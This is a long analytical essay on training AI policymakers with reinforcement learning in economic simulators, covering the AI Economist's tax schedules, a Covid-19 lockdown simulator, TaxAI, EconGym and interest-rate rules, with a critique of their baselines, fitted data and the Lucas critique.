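If people above some income count for a fifth as much as the average person ($G=0.2$) and $\alpha=2$, an elasticity of 0.4 gives a tax rate of 50 per cent, and the rate is lower if people react more strongly to the tax.

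The AI Economist was trained without this formula, yet over five training runs it learned almost the same tax schedule as the Saez tax, and the two did not differ significantly in welfare. No tax and the stylised US federal tax both did much worse. This is probably the study's most solid result, because the correct answer came from outside the simulator. It verifies, in the narrow sense that Oreskes and her colleagues allowed, that the training procedure solves the problem it is supposed to solve, at least when that problem is simple.

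### Why the people have to learn first

No such formula exists for Gather-Trade-Build, where people act a thousand times in a run and affect each other through the market. Training is also much harder. At first, people act at random and mostly wander about, which takes effort and earns nothing, so reinforcement learning may teach them to stand still. High taxes at this stage have the same effect because they take away the little that people earn.

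Zheng and colleagues used the staggered learning described earlier to prevent this. For the first 50 million steps there were no taxes, and the burden of effort rose gradually to its full level. They then introduced taxes, capping every rate at 10 per cent at first and raising the cap to 100 per cent over 27 million steps. During the same period they rewarded the AI policymaker for being unpredictable. This method, called entropy regularisation, adds a bonus of $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi]$ to the training objective, which is large when the system spreads its choices over many options. The tax rates were therefore close to random at first. Since people can see the current rates, they learned how to respond to a wide range of schedules, not only the one the AI policymaker favoured at the time.

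The researchers then shrank the bonus, and after about 30 million steps with taxes, the AI policymaker began to optimize its own score in earnest. When they shrank the bonus too quickly, the policymaker failed to improve, because its scores were misleading while the simulated people had not yet learned to earn a living.

### The lead over the Saez tax

Zheng and colleagues used two kinds of map. One has four quarters joined by passages, and they ran it with four people and with ten. The other has two halves separated by water that nobody can cross, with ten people. On the open map the AI Economist beat the Saez tax by these margins:

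| Welfare score | Four people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, weighted towards low incomes | over 8% | over 2% |
| Equality multiplied by output | over 12% | 8.6% |

It also came first on average on the four versions of the divided map. The only comparison without a significant difference was with the US federal tax, on equality times output, in the version where the two middle-ranked builders start on the richer side.

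The larger margins are less impressive because they are on equality times output, the score the system was trained on, whereas Saez derived his formula to maximise a weighted sum of utilities. On the weighted utility score, which is closer to the formula's purpose, the system's lead falls to about 2 per cent with ten people. The comparison covers only two population sizes, so it can't show whether any lead would persist among thousands.

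The comparison also depends on how carefully researchers tune the competing policy. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity for the Saez tax by regression and reported that the learned policy beat it by 16 per cent on equality times output. For the later versions, they searched for the elasticity that made the Saez tax score highest, and the lead with four people was 12 per cent. Other parts of the set-up also changed, so the better tuning may not explain the whole difference. The later comparison was still fairer, and researchers don't always tune the method they hope to beat so carefully.

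### A schedule that depends on the map

The schedule that the AI Economist learned for four people on the open map has its highest marginal rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and low rates in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. In the US federal schedule, marginal rates rise with income, from 10 to 37 per cent. The Saez tax has rates that fall with income in this world because of how incomes are distributed.

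Under this schedule the least skilled people earned 9 per cent more from trading than under the other taxes, and the most skilled person transferred 46 per cent more to the others. Equality was at least 9 per cent higher. Many more yearly incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins, and 92 per cent fewer fell in the top bracket.

Because rates dip above 160 coins, people can reduce their tax by bunching their income into alternate years. Take a schedule of the same general shape, with made-up rates: 10 per cent up to 39 coins, 40 per cent from 39 to 160, and 10 per cent above that. A builder who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 52.3 coins a year, or 104.6 in total. If she earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other, she pays 68.3. High earners in the simulation discovered this for themselves. They alternated between good years and bad ones, and paid less than they would have on a steady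 income. Zheng and colleagues saw no such behaviour under the US federal tax, where rates only rise with income, so bunching tends to increase the tax owed.

People in the simulator shift income between years to pay less tax, which is good evidence that they look for ways around a policy. The AI Economist lost revenue to this but still collected more than any of the other taxes. However, income shifting is nearly the only form of avoidance the simulator allows. People can't hide income, move abroad, or turn wages into income taxed at a lower rate, so the schedule hasn't been tested against those methods.

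The tax schedule also changes with the map. On the divided map, the upper half has both wood and stone, while the lower half has only stone. When set to maximise equality times output, the AI Economist taxed income between 204 and 510 coins more lightly than income below 84 if the two best builders started in the upper half, and more heavily if they started in the lower half.

Random variation between training runs does not explain why the learned schedules differ between settings. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of schedules as the square root of the summed squared differences in rates. The median distance was 0.15 for two runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in settings with a different map, number of people or welfare score. If rates are written as fractions, these distances correspond to differences of about 6 and 22 percentage points in each of the seven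 brackets.

The researchers take these differences as a sign that the method adapts to its environment. That is right within the simulation, since the best tax may well differ between maps. They also write that the worlds are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules, but someone hoping to learn about real taxes needs such an explanation to know which features of a schedule would hold on a different map. Even the top rate changed between versions of the study. In the 2020 version, the AI Economist taxed income above 510 coins more heavily than either the Saez tax or the US schedule did, while in the journal version it kept that rate low.

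### An accurate estimate that gives the wrong tax

To use the Saez formula, a government needs to know the elasticity. Zheng and colleagues estimated it inside Gather-Trade-Build much as an economist would in a real country, but with far better data. They imposed one flat tax rate on everybody, let people adapt, recorded total income $Z$, and repeated this for many rates. Then they fitted the line

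$$\log Z = \hat e\,\log(1-\tau) + \log Z_0$$

and found a slope $\hat e$ of about 0.87. So if the flat tax goes up from 20 to 40 per cent, total income falls by about 22 per cent.

They also tried the Saez tax with a range of assumed elasticities, retraining the people under each and measuring the resulting welfare. An elasticity of about 3 gave the best result on both welfare scores. Taken literally, that would mean the same tax rise would cut income by 58 per cent, which doesn't happen in the simulated world. In the earlier example with $G=0.2$ and $\alpha=2$, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31 per cent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12 per cent.

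Both numbers are right, but they have different uses. The regression measures how total income responds when everyone's rate changes, while the number used in the formula has to produce good rates in each bracket. The formula's derivation assumes that when high earners work less, others lose only the tax revenue. In Gather-Trade-Build, however, high earners buy their wood and stone from low earners. When the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the best builder buys less, prices and trade fall, and the two least skilled people earn less, although their own incomes never come near that bracket. The formula has no term for their loss, and $e$ is its only adjustable number, so searching for the best results leads to a higher $e$, which lowers rates enough to make up for the missing term.

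Zheng and colleagues think these interactions are a key reason for the mismatch. There may be other reasons, since the formula also doesn't account for income shifted between years, and one of the two welfare scores is not the kind it was designed for. Repeating the comparison with trade switched off would help separate the causes.

In this simulated economy, an economist with flawless data, a standard regression and a respected theory would therefore recommend the wrong tax. The researchers could find the better elasticity only because they could impose the Saez tax repeatedly, with a different value each time, and wait for people's behavior to settle. A government can run the regression but can't experiment this way. Gather-Trade-Build shows that a formula can fail badly when people trade with each other, even if every number in it is measured correctly. It doesn't show that real-world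 estimates of elasticity are too low by a factor of three, or even that they err in this direction, because the size of the gap depends on who sells what to whom on an invented map.

### Does the design escape the Lucas critique?

Zheng and colleagues list as an advantage of their framework that it "does not suffer from the Lucas critique." In the notation of the previous section, behaviour $\theta$ in Gather-Trade-Build changes with the policy rule $\lambda$, because the simulated people learn new strategies as taxes change.

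The bunching of income confirms this part of the claim. A model that estimated behaviour under the US federal tax and held it fixed would not have predicted any bunching, because nobody bunched their income under that tax.

But the simulated people can only adapt within limits the researchers set. Everyone has the same utility function, with the same taste for money and the same dislike of effort. There are 50 possible actions. Skills never change, so no one goes back to school when higher earnings become more attractive. Everyone shares one neural network and differs only in what they observe, such as their own skill and position. If real people differ from these assumptions in ways that affect how they respond to tax, the simulator will predict the wrong $\theta(\lambda)$ for every new $\lambda$, however thoroughly the simulated people adapt.

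The researchers tuned some of these assumptions to the American income distribution of 2018, but matching incomes under one tax system can't show which assumptions are right. Suppose a worker in the one-step economy earns 840 coins when there is no tax. With $\delta = 3.5$, a wage of 20 produces this income. With $\delta = 2$, some other combination of wage and burden of effort produces it too. A 50 per cent tax reduces the first worker's income to 637 coins and the second's to 420. The two models match the same observation perfectly but predict different effects from a new tax, which was Lucas's complaint.

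Zheng and colleagues also assume that people are rational, arguing that high stakes give people a reason to learn the tax system and that facing taxes repeatedly gives them the chance. But the simulated people train for a billion steps, or about a million ten-year runs of a thousand steps each, while a real taxpayer has perhaps fifty tax years in a lifetime and no experience of a new schedule when it arrives. The reported scores therefore describe an economy where everybody has already mastered the tax system. They leave out the years of confusion after a reform, when Leeper and Zha's problem of people guessing at the new regime is at its worst. When Zheng and colleagues had human players try a simplified form of the game for the 2020 version of the study, some players blocked others from reaching wood and stone, which the simulated people in that version had not learned to do.

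So the design answers the Lucas critique to the same extent as any economic model that derives behaviour from people's aims. Economists have built such models since the 1970s, partly in response to Lucas. Reinforcement learning adds the ability to work out behaviour in worlds too complicated to solve on paper, but it doesn't supply the aims.

### Simpler methods do as well

The AI Economist is a neural network that observes the economy every year and may change the tax rates in response. Gasztowtt and colleagues tested whether its observations matter by replacing them all with a list of ones and leaving the network unchanged. In three training runs on Gather-Trade-Build, it did as well as before.

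They conclude that a fixed tax schedule is enough in this world. The original network has a memory, though, so even a blind version could in principle count the years and vary its rates by date. It could not react to events, and evidently didn't need to. Three runs are few, but the finding fits what Zheng and colleagues noticed in pilot experiments, where hiding the map from the AI policymaker made no difference.

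The main reason to give an AI system continuing power over taxes, rather than adopt a schedule it found, would be that it responds well to changing circumstances. Gather-Trade-Build appears to contain no circumstances that call for a response. It has no recessions, wars or new industries, and each run starts from much the same position. A high score there is therefore no evidence that the system would handle a crisis better than a fixed schedule of seven tax rates. Gasztowtt and colleagues say that real economies may well need taxes that respond to events, and that researchers should build more complex simulations to find out.

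They then compared several methods in three other games, each with a conflict between private and common interest. In Harvest, seven people pick apples that grow back only if enough are left nearby, and the policymaker sets three tax rates that depend on how much someone has picked recently. In Clean Up, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, and the policymaker sets payments for picking, for cleaning and for everything else. In the Escape Room, two of five people must give up their own reward to hold a lever so the others can get through a door.

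One competitor was a simple "epsilon-greedy" bandit algorithm, which keeps an average score for each policy on a list, usually picks the best so far, and occasionally picks one at random. Another was the language model method described earlier, run with two small commercial models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives the final score and, in brackets, the number of scored time steps before the method settled. That count excludes the time people needed to adapt to each policy.

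| Method | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | 44.7 (984,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 23.5 (5,050) |
| Epsilon-greedy bandit | 44.0 (587,000) | 38.2 (2,003,000) | 24.0 (4,840) |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 (36,000) | 35.6 (90,000) | 25.3 (32) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 (51,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 24.4 (34) |

In Harvest and the Escape Room, the bandit scored about as well as the AI Economist, and in Harvest it reached that score much sooner. The AI Economist did clearly better only in Clean Up, for a reason that has little to do with economics. Most combinations of the three payments are useless there because the payment for "everything else" has to be close to zero. The bandit treats each combination as a separate option, so it has to try many bad ones. The AI Economist sets each payment separately, so it could quickly learn to keep the "everything else" payment near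 zero.

The language models reached similar scores in Harvest and the Escape Room with far fewer trials. With GPT-4o mini, scoring each policy in Harvest took three runs of 1,000 steps, so 36,000 steps amount to about twelve policies. A country that reforms its income tax once a year would need about twelve years to try that many. It also couldn't return its people to their original state before each new policy, as the Harvest simulation did.

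The models did worse in all three games when Gasztowtt and colleagues removed the description of the game and asked for numbers that would maximise an unspecified function. This suggests that the models drew on knowledge from their training, which would be useful in a real finance ministry. But Harvest and Clean Up come from published research, so a model may have read about them, and a score alone doesn't show whether the model used general economic knowledge or familiarity with the game.

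The models also had a weakness in that they tended to make only small changes to earlier policies and to avoid extreme values, particularly where the right move seemed counterintuitive. In Clean Up, Gemini ended with a payment of about 2.0 for cleaning, while the AI Economist went up to about 2.75 and scored higher. This caution lowers the score in a game, but a government might like it, because the effects of policies close to those already tried are the easiest to predict from past data.

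### Later work on invented worlds

Nobody seems to have published a full independent replication of the AI Economist's lead over the Saez tax. Gasztowtt and colleagues reran the AI Economist, but only to compare it with and without its observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the 8 and 12 per cent figures but qualifies them with "reportedly".

Researchers have extended the approach. *EconGym* (2025) is a testbed with various economic tasks, *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) studies a tax game among several groups, and *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) aims to run macroeconomic models with many learning agents in seconds. If training takes seconds, researchers can vary the geography, skills and preferences thousands of times and report only the features of a tax schedule that persist, which could make their findings less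 dependent on the map.

Another extension reduces the number of trials needed in the simulated world. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the AI policymaker builds its own model of the population and practises largely inside it. Each simulated person has fixed hidden traits, such as skill or preferences. One neural network infers these traits from people's actions over complete runs. A second learns to infer them while a run is still in progress. A third predicts what will happen next from the traits and the policy in force. Zhang and colleagues report higher rewards from fewer trials than established methods in three tasks, including tax design.

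Their set-up is a small version of the larger problem, since an AI policymaker trains in an imperfect model and then has to perform in the world that the model imitates. Because that world is also a program, researchers can measure exactly how much of the promised gain remains there, which nobody can do for a country. However, the set-up leaves out the possibility that people change how they respond to policies. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that each person responds in a fixed way that depends on their traits. People who invent a new form of tax avoidance halfway through would break that assumption.

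These experiments can show that an AI system is good at raising the score it is given. The one-step economy is the best example because the right answer was known. The experiments can also refute general claims. If the Saez formula fails to give the best tax in even one invented world, however unrealistic, then it doesn't always give the best tax.

Recommending a tax to a particular country requires facts about that country, and Gather-Trade-Build contains almost none. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results a first step. They also warn that someone could, "out of ignorance or malice", build an unrepresentative simulator and get biased recommendations from it, or deliberately use a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI system. They therefore want outsiders to be able to inspect the code behind any policy based on a simulation. Inspection would show,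 for example, that the tax on high incomes depends on which side of the water the best builders start, but not which starting position better matches a real country's taxpayers.

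## AI policies trained in simulators fitted to real data

Several research groups have tried to make their simulators resemble a real country more closely than Gather-Trade-Build does. They estimate part of a simulator from official statistics or household surveys, train an AI policymaker in it, and compare its policy with what a government did or with a standard rule. The results sound like claims about a real country, for instance that an AI system would have handled the pandemic better than the governors did. Whether the results support such claims depends on which parts of the simulator were estimated from data, what the AI policy was compared with, and how the policy was scored. Usually the policy is scored in the same simulator the AI system was trained in.

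### Lockdown rules for 51 governments

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Alexander Trott, Sunil Srinivasa and their colleagues applied the AI Economist to Covid-19. The simulated actors are governments rather than people. Each of the 50 US states, plus Washington, D.C., sets its restrictions at one of ten levels of strictness and can change the level at most once every 28 days. The federal government pays everyone a subsidy of $0 to $55 a day, which it can revise every 90 days. Each government learns by reinforcement learning and has its own welfare score.

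Infections follow a textbook model in which susceptible people catch the disease from infected people and later recover or die. In a state with $n$ inhabitants, of whom $S$ are susceptible and $I$ infected,

$$\text{new infections on day } t = \beta_t\,\frac{S_t I_t}{n}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta^0 + \beta^{\pi}\,\pi_{t-29}$$

where $\pi_{t-29}$ is the state's strictness 29 days earlier. Trott and colleagues worked backwards from recorded deaths to infections, assuming that 2 per cent of infected people die and that an infection lasts 14 days on average. This gave them a transmission rate $\beta$ for each state and day, and they fitted the straight line to those rates. They chose a delay of 29 days because the correlation between strictness and transmission was strongest there.

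The unemployment model adds up the effects of past changes in strictness. These effects fade over time at rates estimated from monthly state figures. In the simulation, each employed person produces about $321 a day, a figure that makes total output match American GDP in 2019.

The researchers estimated these relationships on data up to November 2020 and used December to tune them. Given the states' real lockdown rules, the simulator accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in unemployment and 39 per cent of the variance in deaths during 2020. For the first four months of 2021, which the researchers had not used for fitting or tuning, the figures were 54 and 35 per cent. The simulator therefore forecast unemployment respectably and deaths less well, but these figures only measure its accuracy under the rules that states actually used.

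Much of the rest is assumption. The virus never crosses a state line, there is only one variant, and recovered and vaccinated people are fully immune. A given level of strictness always has the same effect on transmission, even if people are tired of staying at home. Trott and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and that the fitted link between strictness and transmission could be spurious. If people stay in because they read about full hospitals just as their governor closes the restaurants, the fitted effect of the closures will include the effect of people's own caution.

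The researchers also assumed how subsidies affect the states. A state's economic score on any day, before rescaling, is $2 - 1/x$, where $x$ is its output, including subsidies, as a fraction of the pre-pandemic level. If a stricter lockdown would reduce output from 90 to 80 per cent of normal, the score falls by 0.139. If a subsidy worth 10 per cent of normal output raises both figures, to 100 and 90, the score falls by only 0.111. The subsidised state therefore loses less by closing, and becomes stricter. This is plausible, but the researchers derived it from the shape of a curve they had chosen rather than estimating it from how governors behaved.

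### Inferring what governments wanted

To say that an AI policy did better than the real one, the researchers needed a welfare score, and no government had published one. They used

$$F = \alpha H + (1-\alpha)E$$

where $H$ is a health index based on deaths and $E$ an economic index based on output. They scaled both so that staying fully open gives $H=0$ and $E=1$, and closing completely gives $H=1$ and $E=0$. The weight $\alpha$ says how much a government cares about health relative to the economy.

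They inferred $\alpha$ from what each government did. They first ran its real policy through the simulator to get its $H$ and $E$. Then they assumed that the best available combinations lie on a curve $E=(1-H)^{x}$, and chose $x$ so that the curve passed through that point. Finally, they picked the $\alpha$ for which that point is the best one on the curve. Setting the derivative of $F$ to zero gives

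$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = x\,(1-H)^{x-1}$$

For a hypothetical government with $H=0.6$ and $E=0.7$, the curve requires $x=0.39$, the right-hand side is 0.68, and $\alpha$ is about 0.41. So this government would appear to care somewhat more about the economy than about health.

This is fairer to the governors than imposing a score on them, but it assumes that each government made the best choice available, which is awkward because the study then reports that AI policies found better ones. If governors chose badly, because they lacked information or were under pressure from lobbyists, then $\alpha$ counts their mistakes as deliberate choices and doesn't measure their priorities.

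With the inferred weights, federal welfare was 4.7 per cent higher under the AI policies than under the real ones, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments also did better. The AI-run states closed more strictly at the start and reopened sooner, which in the simulation led to considerably fewer deaths and somewhat higher average unemployment. The 4.7 per cent gain cannot be converted directly into lives or dollars. For the invented government above, a gain of that size would be equivalent to reducing deaths by about 8 per cent of the difference between the fully open and fully closed levels, at no economic cost.

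The AI federal government paid out 35 billion dollars on average, compared with 630 billion in reality. It paid so little because of how its welfare score is calculated. The federal economic index adds up the states' output, including subsidies, and subtracts the cost of borrowing the money, which is at least a dollar per dollar paid. A subsidy therefore can't raise the index directly, and can only improve the federal score by leading states to be stricter. The score doesn't count the benefit of helping people who lost their jobs pay their rent.

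When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight of health relative to the economy in the federal score, average subsidies rose about 125-fold, to 4.4 trillion dollars. The advice on subsidies therefore depends almost entirely on a weight the researchers had to infer and on how the states respond, which they had to assume.

### Robustness and hindsight

The researchers tested how errors in their estimates of the effects of strictness would change the results. They varied its effect on transmission by up to 15 per cent in either direction and its effect on unemployment by up to 50 per cent, without retraining the AI policies. The AI policies still outperformed the real ones in most combinations and stopped doing so only where the changes were large.

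This is a useful check, and many simulation studies don't include one. But the AI policies could react when the altered epidemic produced more infections, while the simulator replayed the governors' recorded decisions unchanged. Real governors would also have reacted. Every altered version also kept the same equations, so the test covers lockdowns whose effect is 10 per cent weaker than estimated, but not lockdowns whose effect wears off after three months or a virus that arrives from a neighbouring state.

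The AI policies also had the benefit of hindsight. They were trained in a simulator fitted to data from 2020 and then applied from March 2020 onwards, when the real governors had none of those data. Trott and colleagues say the later data stand in for the expert knowledge and experience a government could draw on. Some of that knowledge was surely available, but no expert in March 2020 could have estimated how 51 jurisdictions would respond to lockdowns over the next nine months.

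The researchers chose a simple form of policy, so a reader can partly see what the AI system learned. The probability of each level of strictness depends on a weighted sum of what a state observes. The learned weights make states stricter when more people are infected or susceptible, and more lenient when more have recovered or been vaccinated. States also become much more lenient as time passes, regardless of how the epidemic is going. The date was useful in the simulator because vaccination always began in mid-January 2021, but it would not help in another pandemic. Trott and colleagues point out that a practitioner could spot this and remove the date from the inputs, which is a good argument for using policies that people can read.

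Salesforce went further than the usual disclaimer in declining to endorse real-world use of the study. Its accompanying statement, *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, describes a human rights review that the company commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The reviewers warned that simulation gives policy advice "a veneer of precision and objectivity", and that officials could adjust the settings until the simulation supported a decision they had already made. Salesforce left interactive controls off the public website and required anyone who wanted the code to state their purpose and accept a code of conduct.

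### Taxpayers with real savings

Trott and colleagues had a real policy to compare theirs with. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses real data mainly to set households' initial wealth. It simulates up to 10,000 households with the Bewley-Aiyagari model, a standard economic model in which earning power varies at random and households can't insure against a fall in it. Households choose how much to work and save, and they save for bad years because they can't borrow.

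Each household's starting wealth comes from the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the US Federal Reserve asks families what they own and owe. The researchers also set the maximum working hours so that the ratio of wealth to income matched the survey. They assigned fixed values to the remaining constants, such as how much people dislike work. The government chooses public spending and the two parameters $\tau$ and $\xi$ of an income tax,

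$$T(i) = i - (1-\tau)\,\frac{i^{\,1-\xi}}{1-\xi}$$

with two more for a wealth tax. If $\xi=0$, this is a flat tax at rate $\tau$. If $\xi$ is positive, the marginal rate $1-(1-\tau)\,i^{-\xi}$ rises with income. The survey provides no information about how people respond to any of these taxes. As in Gather-Trade-Build, the responses come from reinforcement learning and an assumed utility function.

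Mi and colleagues compared nine methods. In seven of them, both the government and the households learn by reinforcement learning. With welfare as the goal and 100 households, the best of the seven scored 3,722. A genetic algorithm, which creates new tax policies from the best earlier ones, scored 6.9. A "free market" without taxes scored 2.9 and collapsed after one year.

A lead of more than 500 to one is suspiciously large, and differences in how households behave could explain it. In the free market, households decide at random how much to work and save. Under the genetic algorithm, they follow a fixed formula from earlier economic research. They learn to raise their own utility only under the other seven tax systems. Because the welfare score is the sum of those utilities, the comparison can't separate the effect of better taxes from that of more competent households. To isolate the effect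 of taxes, the researchers could have trained households in the same way under every tax system, including no tax. They also left the actual US tax system out of the nine, so the results don't show that any learned policy would improve on it.

The scores also depend on the size of the simulated population. When the goal was GDP, the genetic algorithm reached a GDP per person of 170 million in the simulator's units with 10 households, five times as much as the best reinforcement learning method. With 100 households it reached 15 million, slightly less than the best reinforcement learning method. Simulating more households doesn't change the country being modeled, so at least one of those figures is of little use for judging tax policy.

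The simulated households also learned to pay less tax by working and consuming less. Mi and colleagues call this tax evasion, but it is legal, and households in the model cannot hide income. The researchers describe TaxAI as the most realistic simulator for optimal tax policy, though they warn against applying it rashly to the real world.

### Pensions that last 165 years

*EconGym*, a successor by some of the same researchers, adds central banks, pension authorities and several kinds of firm, and it does compare AI policies with real ones. In the main experiments, its households imitate the families in the 2022 survey (a technique called behaviour cloning) rather than optimising as before.

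Imitation makes the households realistic under the rules of 2022, but a single survey can't show how a family changes its behaviour when the rules change. For the Economic World Model, Mi and colleagues later used repeated interviews, which at least follow the same households over time. In EconGym, a household observes its own wealth, education and age, along with some averages for the rich and the poor, but not the retirement age. So if the government raises that age from 65 to 70, a 40-year-old can't respond to the prospect of five more years of earnings by saving less.

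In the pension experiment, a thousand such households live through decades of low birth rates while a pension authority sets the retirement age, the contribution rate and the growth of payments. An authority trained by reinforcement learning kept the pension fund going for 165 years, nearly a century longer than one that left the retirement age at 67. A language model achieved high utility per person, but its fund ran out sooner. A rule from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) kept the fund going longer than the fixed retirement age did, but not as long as the learned policy.

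No government would follow the losing policy in this comparison for long. It keeps today's retirement age while the fund runs out of money, whereas the US Congress, facing a shortfall in 1983, legislated a gradual rise from 65 to 67. Current rules are a fair baseline over three or four years, but over a century the comparison mostly shows that adjusting a pension system, as the IMF's rule also does, works better than never adjusting it.

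*EconGym* also tested 33 combinations of tax authority, pension authority and central bank. In the table, "DDPG" and "PPO" are reinforcement learning algorithms, the Taylor rule is a formula for setting interest rates, and the years are how long the simulated economy lasted.

| Taxes | Pensions | Central bank | Years | GDP (billions) | Welfare (millions) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real policy | none | Real policy | 73 | 23.3 | 1.26 | 0.36 |
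| Saez tax | IMF rule | Taylor rule | 84 | 18.4 | 1.26 | 0.47 |
| Saez tax | DDPG | Language model | 78 | 30.6 | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| Saez tax | DDPG | Real policy | 49 | 11.2 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| Saez tax | DDPG | PPO | 49 | 11.2 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 7 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

The researchers conclude that mixtures of economic rules and AI consistently do best. Their main example, in the third row, has the highest GDP of all 33 and a low Gini index, but its welfare is 7 per cent below that of the real tax and interest rate policies in the first row. Replacing its language model with real interest rates cuts GDP by almost two thirds, so its success depends on that particular combination and doesn't show that mixtures in general do best. The optimizer's curse applies to this example too, because it is the best of 33 on GDP.

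The fourth and fifth rows are identical in every column, including two that the table here leaves out, although different central banks were in charge. Another pair among the 33 matches in the same way. Either the central bank made no difference in those runs or the results contain an error. Either way, the figures cannot support fine comparisons between AI systems.

The clearest failures are the economies run entirely by AI. With the same type of AI in all three posts, the economy lasted 7 years under language models, 2 years under DDPG, and 5 and 54 years in two entries using PPO. There is no reason to trust a system with a real economy if it can't keep a simplified one going, but these failures are weaker evidence of what a better-trained system could do.

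The researchers measured realism by running the simulator under the real policies of 2022 and comparing its households with the survey. The match improved as the number of households rose from 10 to 100,000. This is expected, because the households imitate that same survey and a larger sample has less random noise. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tuned the effects of government policy to real responses, because few public datasets record both a policy and how people reacted to it.

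### Beating the Federal Reserve on paper

Interest rates seem a better case for this method, since central banks change them often and publish long records. Many economists describe the choice with a rule like the one John Taylor proposed in 1993:

$$i = 2 + p + 0.5\,(p-2) + 0.5\,g$$

Here $i$ is the interest rate, $p$ is inflation, and $g$ is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 3 per cent and a gap of 1 per cent, the rule gives an interest rate of 6 per cent. Reinforcement learning can search for better coefficients or for a rule with a different form, such as one that responds more strongly to high inflation than to low.

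In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) used quarterly American data from mid-1987 to mid-2007 to estimate equations for how the economy moves from one quarter to the next. They trained interest-rate rules to keep inflation and the output gap near their targets, then tested the rules in counterfactual histories. The rules performed better than the Federal Reserve's actual interest rates. They report that when a neural network represents the economy, nonlinear rules reduce the central bank's loss, the penalty for missing its targets, by over 43 per cent.

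No central bank used these rules in those twenty years, so researchers have to use the model to estimate what would have happened. Typically, they first use the fitted equations to work out each quarter's shocks, the part of inflation and output that the equations can't explain. They then rerun history with the same shocks, but with the learned rule setting the interest rate and the equations determining inflation and output. Finally, they compare the loss on this simulated path with the loss on the real one.

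This approach is valid only if the equations stay the same when the policy rule changes, an assumption that Hinterlang and Tänzer state and Lucas criticized. But even if the equations never change, estimating them poses a problem.

Let $y$ be the distance of inflation from its target and $r$ the central bank's response, and suppose the economy follows

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t - b\,r_t + \varepsilon_t$$

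where $\varepsilon$ is a random shock with a variance of 1. The central bank has always used the rule $r_t = \phi\,y_t$ with $\phi=1$. The data then reveal how $y_{t+1}$ depends on $y_t$, which is the difference $a-b$, but not $a$ and $b$ separately. If the difference is 0.5, economy A with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.4$ fits the record perfectly, and so does economy B with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$. In A, interest rates are powerful. In B, they are weak and inflation fades mostly by itself.

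An optimiser that wants stable inflation will choose $\phi=a/b$, which cancels the effect of this quarter's inflation on the next. That is 2.25 in economy A and 6 in economy B. The variance of inflation is $1/(1-(a-b\phi)^2)$, as long as $a-b\phi$ lies between −1 and 1:

| Rule | Variance in economy A | Variance in economy B |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi=1$ (the past rule) | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| $\phi=1.5$ | 1.10 | 1.25 |
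| $\phi=2.25$ | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| $\phi=6$ | grows without limit | 1.00 |

Suppose the researchers happen to fit economy B, but the country is economy A. Their simulator reproduces the past exactly and predicts that $\phi=6$ will reduce the variance of inflation by a quarter. When the central bank adopts this value, each deviation of inflation from the target leads to one that is 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction, so the swings keep growing.

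The real Federal Reserve did not follow a fixed rule exactly, and its departures carry information about $b$. But the sample has only 80 quarters. If the departures are typically one-fourth as large as the shocks, the standard error of the estimate of $b$ is about 0.45, which is larger than the value of $b$ in either economy. Fitting a neural network requires estimating many more numbers from the same data.

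Hinterlang and Tänzer partly address this problem by also comparing their rules in a DSGE model, a type in which households and firms plan ahead and respond to what they expect the central bank to do. They report that the comparison indicates robustness. This is stronger evidence than another win in the model used to train the rules, because there is no particular reason to expect a rule that exploits an error in one model to succeed in a different one. However, the comparison can't reveal an error that both models share.

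More recent work also uses reinforcement learning to model the public. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England staff paper, proposes it as a general approach to bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work out the best plan. A simulator with such learners could let the public adapt to each new interest-rate rule, but researchers would still have to assume what the public wants, as in Gather-Trade-Build.

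### Data near the old policy, rewards far from it

In all three designs, the data constrain the simulator only near policies that governments have used, while the AI policymaker earns its reward by finding different ones. Fitting the simulator more carefully makes it more accurate where there are data, but the optimiser may move outside that range. The simulator gives no warning when this happens, because it calculates a score for an interest rate of 40 per cent in the same way as for one of 4 per cent.

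The studies differ in how wide a range of policies their data cover. The pandemic study has its best data on lockdowns, because 51 governments chose different levels of strictness in the same months. Its data on subsidies are the weakest, since one federal government made only a handful of payments. The interest-rate data include many decisions but only one economy, and they end just before the financial crisis, so they leave out the years afterward when the Federal Reserve held rates near zero. A single survey from 2022 covers only one set of tax and pension rules.

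Researchers could discourage the AI policymaker from choosing policies far outside the data by subtracting from its score a penalty that grows with the distance from past policy. In the inflation example, a penalty that stopped the optimiser at $\phi=1.5$ would reduce the variance by 18 per cent in economy A and by 6 per cent in economy B. A central bank could adopt that rule without knowing which economy it was in. If the change were modest in Leeper and Zha's sense, the public would also have little reason to change its expectations.

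The pandemic study's limits on how often governments can act slow a policy down, but they don't keep it near anything governments have tried. A penalty on distance from past policy would do that, but the predicted gains would be smaller. Someone would also have to judge how large to make the penalty, because nobody has the data to show how far from past policy the simulator remains reliable.

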